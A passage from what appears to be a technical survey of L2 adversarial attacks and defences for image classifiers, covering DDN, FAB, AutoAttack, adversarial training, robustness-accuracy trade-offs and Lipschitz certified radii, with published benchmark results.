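| Best of all attacks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 3% | 80% |

(The gradient attacks on ABS, described below, used numerical estimates of the gradient.)

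The Boundary Attack reduced the network's median distance to 1.4. When a black-box attack outperforms white-box attacks, as this one did, it is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, although this network was not designed to hide its gradients. Schott and colleagues say that the network's L2 perturbations are as small as an undefended network's. This slightly understates its robustness, since its median distance was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the undefended network, and its accuracy at a budget of 1.5 was 35%, compared with 8%.

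The third column shows that it is risky to rely on the Boundary Attack alone. The network in that column first rounds every pixel to black or white. The Boundary Attack gave it a median distance of 3.3, whereas DeepFool found perturbations of length 1.0. The gradient attacks on this network skipped the rounding step when computing gradients, as in BPDA.

### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Schott and colleagues' own defence, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), learns a separate generator for each digit. A generator G_c turns a short vector z into an image of digit c. To classify an image x, ABS searches each generator for the vector that gives the highest value of

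−‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − (a penalty for unusual z),

and then picks the digit with the highest result. It tries 8,000 random vectors per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Defense-GAN also redraws the image, but it passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which an attacker can still fool. ABS has no second classifier.

This design makes it possible to estimate a lower bound on the minimum distance. Suppose the closest image that the correct generator can produce is at distance a from the input, and the closest that any wrong generator can produce is at distance d. If an attacker moves the input by ε, the first distance is at most a + ε and the second is at least d − ε, so, ignoring the penalty on z, the label cannot change while ε is less than (d − a)/2. With the penalty included, the mean bound over the MNIST test set was 0.69. The bound is an estimate rather than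 a certificate because it assumes that the search found the best possible vector for each wrong digit.

Schott and colleagues also designed an attack against ABS, which moves the image step by step towards the best drawing of another digit. They acknowledge that the search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which may have made the defence look stronger than it is.

Later work has not resolved that doubt. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) copied the ABS results without running new attacks and labelled them upper bounds. Chen, Xie and Zhu's attack did target ABS and was more effective than BPDA. A preliminary version of ABS classified only 54% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

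### Separating direction from length

Carlini and Wagner's attack was slow mainly because it had to find a good constant c for every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no such constant. It keeps a perturbation δ and a separate target length ε, which starts at 1. Each iteration of the untargeted attack does the following:

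1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image and rescale it to length α.
2. Add it to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image already has a wrong label, and by 1.05 if it does not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, which places the new image on a sphere around the original.
5. Clip the pixels to the permitted range and round them to whole brightness steps.

The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the attack, which returns the smallest successful perturbation found. Rescaling the gradient corrects for the enormous changes in its size that had caused problems for cross-entropy attacks, unless the gradient has already been rounded to zero.

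On the two-pixel classifier, whose boundary is 0.6 away, the gradient points straight at the boundary, so the perturbation's direction is already right and only its length ε needs adjusting. ε rises to 1.05, then shrinks by 5% at a time until it reaches 0.629 and then 0.597, which is too short to cross the boundary, so it grows to 0.627. One decrease and one increase multiply ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps brings it slightly closer to the boundary. After 47 iterations, with the rounding left out, the attack has found a successful perturbation of length 0.601.

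The choice of 5% also comes from a calculation. A hundred decreases in a row take ε from 1 to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. At roughly this length, rounding leaves a change of one brightness step in one value, so an attack of 100 iterations can reach the smallest perturbation that an image file can record.

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The times are for all 1,000 images.

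| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Success | Mean L2 length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 54,007 | 100% | 1.40 | 14 min |
| | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.46 | 1.5 s |
| | DeepFool | 98 | 75.4% | 1.97 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 36,009 | 100% | 0.154 | 30 min |
| | DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| | DeepFool | 25 | 99.7% | 0.180 | – |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 21,309 | 100% | 0.47 | 35 h |
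| | DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.38 | 10 min |
| | DeepFool | 41 | 98.5% | 0.38 | – |

With 100 gradients, DDN came within 5% of Carlini and Wagner's result on MNIST and did better on the other two datasets. When Rony and colleagues limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100 iterations, it was always worse than DDN, even after they tuned it for each dataset.

DDN's largest improvement was in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner had published a mean distance of 2.22 to the hardest of 100 wrong classes. DDN reached 1.71 with 100 iterations and 1.22 with 1,000. The two evaluations used different images, but that is unlikely to explain a reduction of almost half.

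These results also correct an earlier measurement of DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean distance of 0.85 for it on CIFAR-10, five times the figure for their own attack. Rony and colleagues, using a newer implementation on a network of the same design, got 0.180. Brendel and colleagues' median was also much lower, at 0.13, so the fivefold gap probably came from the earlier implementation. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median was even shorter than DDN's, at 0.27 against 0.32, perhaps because DDN had to round its images at every iteration.

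DeepFool is much less reliable on networks trained to be robust. Rony and colleagues tested Madry and colleagues' MNIST network with three gradient attacks.

| Attack | Mean L2 length | Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 4.96 | 93.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.08 | 73.0% |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.84 | 69.9% |
| Shortest of the three for each image | 1.69 | 67.3% |

The apparent mean distance fell by two-thirds for the same network. Taking the shortest perturbation found for each image improved on DDN by 8%, so the other two attacks must have done better on some images. Even the last row greatly overstated the network's robustness, since Schott and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 35% at the same budget, mostly because of the Boundary Attack. Three gradient attacks that share a weakness can produce fairly similar results that are all wrong.

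### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, even if it has taken an indirect route. The FAB attack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but adds several ways to stay close to the original image. At each iteration, FAB approximates the boundary by a flat surface and finds two points on it, the nearest to the current image and the nearest to the original. Both calculations respect the limits on pixel values, which DeepFool enforces only afterwards by clipping. FAB then moves to a weighted average of the two points, with a small overshoot.

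Once the classifier mislabels the image, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it can find several adversarial examples in one run, each closer to the original than the last. A final search along the line between the best example and the original reduces the distance further. The attack can also restart from random points.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change FAB's steps, as with DeepFool. Croce and Hein showed the benefit of this on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A standard gradient attack on the cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a better step size to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% with no adjustment.

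Croce and Hein tested L2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five budgets each. In the table, "PGD" is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy. The last column gives the most by which each attack's result exceeded the best attack's in any of the 30 tests.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 91.4 points |
| Carlini and Wagner | 45.1% | 65.4 points |
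| PGD, 100 restarts | 44.9% | 64.8 points |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 36.4% | 8.4 points |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.6% | 1.6 points |

The averages include an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations, on which FAB had a particularly large advantage. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under L2, reducing average robust accuracy to 31.8%, compared with 33.2% for FAB. FAB's main strength is that it never failed severely in these tests.

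### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers most often tested their own defences with PGD, whose results depend on the step size they choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this choice with a version called APGD. It starts with steps twice as long as the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found.

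They also replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

−(z_y − the largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

For logits of 6, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −3/5. Multiplying the logits by 100 does not change it, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.055 to practically zero. The choice of loss made little difference to L2 attacks on the networks Croce and Hein tested, though APGD was usually the strongest form of PGD.

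AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy.
- APGD on a targeted version of the new loss, with nine target classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, also with nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, covering L∞ and L2 perturbations. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

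RobustBench made AutoAttack its common test, so results no longer depend on attacks chosen by each classifier's designers. By 2022, its leaderboard covered more than 120 classifiers, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Each entry gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack, which is the tighter upper bound on robustness.

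### Comparing the attacks themselves

Classifier leaderboards do not rank attacks, and published comparisons of attacks often gave them unequal amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (2024) runs gradient attacks against the same robust and ordinary networks with the same limit on computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that the benchmark counts every forward and backward pass and records the best perturbation found during an attack, whereas many software libraries return only the last one.

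For each network, AttackBench combines the results of all the attacks into one curve, which shows the network's lowest accuracy under any of them at each perturbation size. An attack scores well if its own curve is close to this one, and its average score across networks determines its overall rank. The combined curve is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, as the three gradient attacks did on the MNIST network, the best of them can still get a perfect score.

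DDN and FAB are still among the standard minimum-norm attacks. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, list both, along with two newer methods from 2021, including FMN, which also adjusts its search radius as it runs. In their tests with L1 budgets, APGD fooled slightly more images than FMN on all four CIFAR networks. FMN did better on both ImageNet networks, and on one of them it fooled 76.0% of images while APGD fooled 63.5%. The order could differ under L2, but the result is another reason to run several attacks and keep the best perturbation for each image.

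## Training on L2 adversarial examples, from 2017

A fast attack can be used to generate training examples as well as to test a finished network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples in 2014, but those networks failed against attacks with more steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained on multi-step examples instead in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and their defence remained effective when Athalye and colleagues retested it in 2018. They trained their networks against L∞ perturbations, but the method works for any norm.

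### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the highest cross-entropy within the ball is below log 2, the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no permitted perturbation changes the label. This guarantee requires the true maximum, and training only estimates it.

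For a two-class linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. An L2 attacker with budget ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, so the worst-case loss for a correctly labelled image is

log(1 + exp(−(f(x) − ε‖w‖₂))).

The two-pixel classifier from earlier sections has f(x) = 3 and ‖w‖₂ = 5. Its ordinary loss is 0.05, and its worst-case loss at ε = 0.5 is 0.47. Doubling all the weights and the constant term lowers the worst-case loss to 0.31, because the boundary is 0.6 away, out of the attacker's reach. At ε = 0.8 the attacker can reach it, and doubling the weights raises the worst-case loss from 1.31 to 2.13. Larger logits made defensive distillation look robust, but they do not help with this objective when the boundary is too close, so training has to move the boundary.

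For a deep network, Mądry and colleagues estimate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from a random point in the ball. Each step moves the image in the same direction as the fast gradient methods do. For L2, a step of size α along the input gradient g is

δ ← δ + αg/‖g‖₂,

and if the result is longer than ε, the projection shortens it:

δ ← εδ/‖δ‖₂.

For example, a perturbation of (−0.48, −0.64) has length 0.8. With a budget of 0.5, the projection multiplies it by 0.625 and returns (−0.3, −0.4). The L∞ projection instead limits each value separately to between −ε and ε, which can change the perturbation's direction. With either projection, the attack also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

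On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps of size 2/255 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The seven extra gradients per image increase the computation needed for training roughly eightfold. On MNIST, they used 40 steps and a budget of 0.3.

### Why the inner problem proved tractable

A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the ball, so a gradient attack might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. PGD had found many different maxima of nearly the same height, so a few runs gave a good estimate of the highest loss it could reach.

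Madry et al. conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima of the loss, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their experiment used only L∞ balls, and the same kind of search later failed badly under L2 on MNIST.

The outer problem needs a gradient with respect to the weights, but the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. By Danskin's theorem, if the worst perturbation is unique and the loss is smooth, the gradient of the maximum equals the ordinary gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. Training can therefore treat the adversarial image as a normal training image. The theorem does not strictly apply, because rectified linear neurons break the smoothness condition and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily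 during training.

### Why capacity matters

A simple boundary may separate two sets of points but cut through the balls around them. A robust classifier has to keep each whole ball on the correct side, which can take a more complicated boundary and a larger network. Mądry and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training images | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
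|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | One-step examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | One-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on unaltered images but by only 2.1 points under attack. Capacity mattered more on MNIST, where small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify the digits when trained on ordinary images.

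The networks trained on one-step examples classified those examples more accurately than unaltered images, but they misclassified every PGD example. One-step attacks produce such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them.

### L∞-trained networks under L2 attack

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their L∞-trained networks with an L2 version of PGD. They reported that the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" even at a budget of 4.5, but noted that perturbations of length 4 could confuse people too. Schott and colleagues' median distance of 1.4 for this network contradicted that result. Tramèr and Boneh later trained a network of the same design in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) and found the same discrepancy on 1,000 digits at an L2 budget of 2.

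| Attack | Ordinary network | L∞-trained network | L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| Best attack for each image | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% |

L∞ training had therefore provided almost no protection at this budget. The cause is in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had found that this layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three compared a pixel with a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh found thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.7. A filter of the form max(0, α(x − 0.3)) outputs zero for a black pixel, even after an L∞ attacker has raised the pixel by the full 0.3.

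An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 44 black pixels just past the threshold, or four pixels all the way to white. But the gradient through the filter is zero until a pixel has crossed the threshold, so it doesn't show which pixels to change. The Boundary Attack still finds these pixels because it does not use gradients. PGD worked well for the norm the network was trained on because an L∞ attack within the budget rarely crosses the thresholds.

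On CIFAR-10, some of the robustness does transfer. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Rony and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network and 0.1% for a network with ordinary training. The 56.1% might be too high because they used only gradient attacks, but this is probably less of a problem than on MNIST, since photographs have few of the purely black and white pixels that made thresholds effective there.

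### Training with DDN

Rony and colleagues generated training examples with their own L2 attack, DDN. PGD training searches the L2 ball for the point with the highest loss, while DDN training searches for the nearest adversarial example and shortens its perturbation if it exceeds the budget. If the budget is 1 and the boundary is 0.2 from an image, the training example lies just across the boundary, even if the loss is much higher at a distance of 1. Repeating this gradually pushes the boundary outwards. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical basis of the min-max objective, but note that PGD training also relies on approximations.

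Rony et al. (2019) trained on perturbations with a maximum L2 norm of 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. They used 100 DDN iterations for every training step, which takes far more computation than seven-step PGD. To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained the network on ordinary images for 200 epochs and then on adversarial images for only 30.

They tested each network with DDN, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and kept the shortest perturbation for each image.

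| Dataset and L2 budget | Ordinary training | Mądry and colleagues (L∞) | DDN training (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | – | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks for L∞, but the test was for L2. The comparison with them therefore shows the benefit of training for the norm used in the test, and does not show that DDN generates better training examples than PGD. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network, trained with L2 PGD, is a fairer comparison. It scored 71.8% at a budget of 2.0, close to the 74.8% for DDN training, and its test included the Boundary Attack, which Rony and colleagues did not use.

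The DDN-trained networks were also robust to attacks not used in their training. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1.5, accuracy was 87.6% under DDN and 88.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 0.13 for a network trained without adversarial examples. Most of the adversarial photographs still looked like their original class.

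### Robustness to several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple artificial task, a single network cannot resist several kinds of perturbation. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, while each of d weak features has mean ηy and variance 1, with η proportional to 1/√d. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of y, but the sum of all d can predict it reliably.

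An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature to look like the opposite class, without changing the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature instead. After the L∞ attack on an example labelled +1, the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. The L1 attack on an example labelled −1 produces exactly the same distribution of features. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so its accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100%, and its average error is at least one half.

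Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for L∞ and L1, but flipping one feature from −1 to +1 is also a change of size 2 in L2. The same proof therefore rules out simultaneous robustness to L∞ perturbations of size 2η and L2 perturbations of size 2. They caution that the task is much simpler than classifying real images and that the conflict may not be inevitable in practice.

The experiments tested two ways of training against several attacks. The "max" method trains on whichever attack causes the highest loss for each image, and the "avg" method trains on all of them. On MNIST, the perturbation budgets were 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2.

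| Training | No attack | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The conflict comes partly from the budgets. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, more than four times the length used in L2 training, so the L2-trained network's collapse under L∞ attacks is not surprising.

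The lowest of the three specialists' scores was 71.8%, so without a trade-off one network could in principle reach that accuracy against all three attacks. The best result was 52.4%. Gradient masking accounts for some of the shortfall, because both jointly trained networks also learned thresholds. With the "max" method, accuracy was 75.7% under L2 PGD but fell to 56.0% under the best attack for each image. PGD training therefore produced masked gradients, which is evidence against the idea that training on a strong gradient attack prevents them.

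The trade-off was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh tested L∞ and L1 but not L2. Their best network scored 61.1% against both attacks, compared with a possible 66.2%. A later CIFAR-10 network by Maini, Wong and Kolter trained against L∞, L1 and L2 together. In tests by Shirian and colleagues, it labelled 81.7% of unaltered images correctly, below the 89.0% for DDN training, though the two networks have different architectures.

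### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks with L2 PGD at several budgets and tested each network at its training budget. The CIFAR-10 budgets below are converted from steps of 1/255.

| Dataset and L2 budget | No attack, ordinary | No attack, L2-trained | Under PGD, ordinary | Under PGD, L2-trained |
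|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 56.4% | 88.6% |
| MNIST, 2.5 | 99.3% | 97.8% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 92.2% | 91.8% | 45.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.31 | 92.2% | 88.4% | 8.8% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 92.2% | 75.8% | 3.3% | 39.8% |

The accuracies under attack are probably too high, especially on MNIST. PGD left the ordinary MNIST network with 46.4% accuracy at a budget of 2.5, while Rony and colleagues' attacks reduced a similar network to 9.2% at a smaller budget of 2.0. Accuracy without an attack does not depend on the quality of the test-time attack, and it clearly falls as the training budget grows.

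With few training images, L2 adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images, particularly on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew. Mixing unaltered images into the training set recovered some accuracy on such images but reduced robustness. At the largest perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, mixing raised accuracy on unaltered images from 75.8% to 81.7% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 39.8% to 34.5%.

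Tsipras and colleagues argue that the cost may be unavoidable. They introduced the artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh later used, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy, but an L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η reverses them all. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on unaltered examples has a robust accuracy of at most

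(p/(1 − p))δ,

where p is the strong feature's reliability. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% for both.

This conflict depends on measuring perturbations in L∞. Let η = 3/√d, the smallest value for which Tsipras and colleagues give 99% accuracy. Reversing all the weak features then requires an L2 perturbation of length 6, while flipping the strong feature requires only 2. The average of the weak features is correct 99.9% of the time without an attack and 97.7% of the time at an L2 budget of 1, more often than the strong feature in both cases. The example shows how robustness can reduce accuracy in general, but it does not explain the losses in the L2 experiments.

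*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also challenges the argument for L∞, objecting that the perturbed examples are not proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. If the strong feature already indicates the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak features, all the evidence favours that class, so the classifier should change its prediction.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes are rarely close together in the standard test sets. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on those images. Existing training methods may still be unable to find one, a possibility Tsipras and colleagues allow for.

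### More data

A shortage of training images may explain some of the loss of accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes with d features, centred on θ and −θ, where θ has length √d and each feature has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). They proved that one labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% accuracy, but that robustness to L∞ perturbations of size up to ε requires roughly ε²√d examples, up to a factor of log d, whatever the learning algorithm.

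A rough calculation shows why. A classifier learned from one example has weights w that are mostly noise. An ordinary test example still scores about d, because the noise largely cancels. An L∞ attacker can make the noise in every weight lower the score, by a total of ε‖w‖₁, or about εd^(5/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attacker's effect falls below d once n is about ε²√d.

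Schmidt and colleagues left L2 to future work, but the same calculation applies. An L2 attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, or about εd^(3/4), so one training example is enough for ε up to roughly d^(1/4). In this model, only robustness to larger L2 perturbations needs extra data.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used L∞ training. The network correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images. Under attack, it correctly classified essentially all the training images but only 47% of the test images. Ordinary networks rarely overfit this much on image datasets.

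New labelled images are expensive, so researchers turned to unlabelled ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. An ordinary classifier selected the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each class and labelled them, and a second network then trained for robustness on both the original and the added images. Ordinary training on the extra images raised clean accuracy by 0.4% but did not make the network robust.

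*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured how the amount of extra data affects L∞ robustness at 8/255. Increasing the extra data from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 percentage points. A different selection of 500,000 images added another 0.71 points over the 2019 set. The images have to resemble CIFAR-10, but a larger selection contains more pictures that belong to none of its classes.

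Image generators avoid this limit because they can produce as many pictures of a class as needed. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, reproduces part of the RobustBench table for L∞. Two of the leading CIFAR-10 entries it lists, both from 2023, each used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. Both networks had 70 layers and were wider than Rony and colleagues' network, which had 28 layers.

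### The L2 record in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of RobustBench's classifiers with that of ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 table for an L2 budget of 0.5 had 20 entries, published between 2019 and 2024. The best was a 70-layer network with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The network's accuracy was 95.51% on unaltered images and 87.28% under AutoAttack.

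An attacker could therefore change a correct label to a wrong one for about 8% of the test images, compared with 21% for Rony and colleagues' network. The older figure was measured with different attacks, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference. MeanSparse can account for only part of the gain, since it is applied to a network that adversarial training has already made robust. The record network has the same architecture as one of the 2023 entries trained on synthetic images.

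No comparable record exists for ImageNet. The four RobustBench tables in Bunzel's study cover ImageNet only for L∞. Scionis and colleagues report 15.5% at an L2 budget of 3.0, but this result is for one classifier and is weak evidence of what the best training could achieve.

On average, the 20 L2 entries had 91.79% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 7.71 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. Much of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.50 points for L2 entries and 7.59 for L∞ entries. Bunzel attributes the smaller gap under L2 to the weaker budget.

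The record network was 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and another entry was ahead by 0.40, but neither result shows that robustness no longer reduces accuracy. Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary network with the record holder's architecture, so used a 40-layer one instead. All nine L2 entries with an exact match were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by between 0.84 and 6.95 points. The ordinary networks' scores also came from earlier papers and public code, so differences in training recipes and data can hide some of the accuracy lost to robustness. A fairer test would train an ordinary 70-layer network on the same images as the robust one.

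## Guarantees from Lipschitz bounds, 2013 to 2019

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack but does not guarantee that they will withstand every perturbation of a given size. Szegedy and colleagues took the first step towards such a guarantee in 2013, when they bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a perturbation.

### From layers to a certified radius

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. A layer of rectified linear neurons computes h(x) = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights. If the input moves by r, then Wx + b moves by Wr. Replacing negative values with zero never pushes two vectors further apart, so

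‖h(x + r) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖Wr‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖r‖₂.

Here ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, W has very many rows and columns. A Fourier transform splits it into a small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the largest singular value among these matrices gives the bound.

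Each layer can multiply the size of a perturbation by at most its Lipschitz constant, so a network whose layers have constants L₁ to L_K has a constant of at most L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second-highest. A perturbation r moves the vector of logits by at most L‖r‖₂. This movement closes the gap fastest if the top logit falls and a rival rises by the same amount. Each then changes by at most L‖r‖₂/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖r‖₂. The label therefore cannot change while

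‖r‖₂ < M / (√2 L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the result in this form. Applying it requires only the logits and L, which is the same for every image.

For the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, with f(x) = 3 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, the boundary is 0.6 from x. If the two logits are f/2 and −f/2, then M = 3 and L = 5/√2, and the formula gives exactly 0.6. If the logits are f and 0, the labels are the same but L = 5, and the certified radius drops to 0.42 because the formula allows for a rise in the second logit, even though that logit is constant.

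### The AlexNet bound

Szegedy and colleagues published bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its fully connected ones. The product is about 793,000. A logit margin of 10 therefore certifies a radius of

10 / (1.414 × 793,000) ≈ 0.000009.

Changing one colour value by one brightness step moves an image by 0.0039 in L2 distance, over 400 times the certified radius, so the certificate covers no other image that an ordinary file could store.

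Even this radius may be too large, because the calculation assumes that max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, never stretches a perturbation. That assumption fails when windows overlap, as AlexNet's do, because one value can then be the largest in up to four windows. A later bound by Tsuzuku and colleagues allows for this with a factor of √4, or 2, at each such layer.

The tiny certified radius is only a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to fool AlexNet. DeepFool needed perturbations with an L2 length of about 0.5 to fool CaffeNet, a close relative, and that length is more than 50,000 times AlexNet's certified radius. The true distance could be anywhere between the two figures, but there are good reasons to think the certified radius is far too low.

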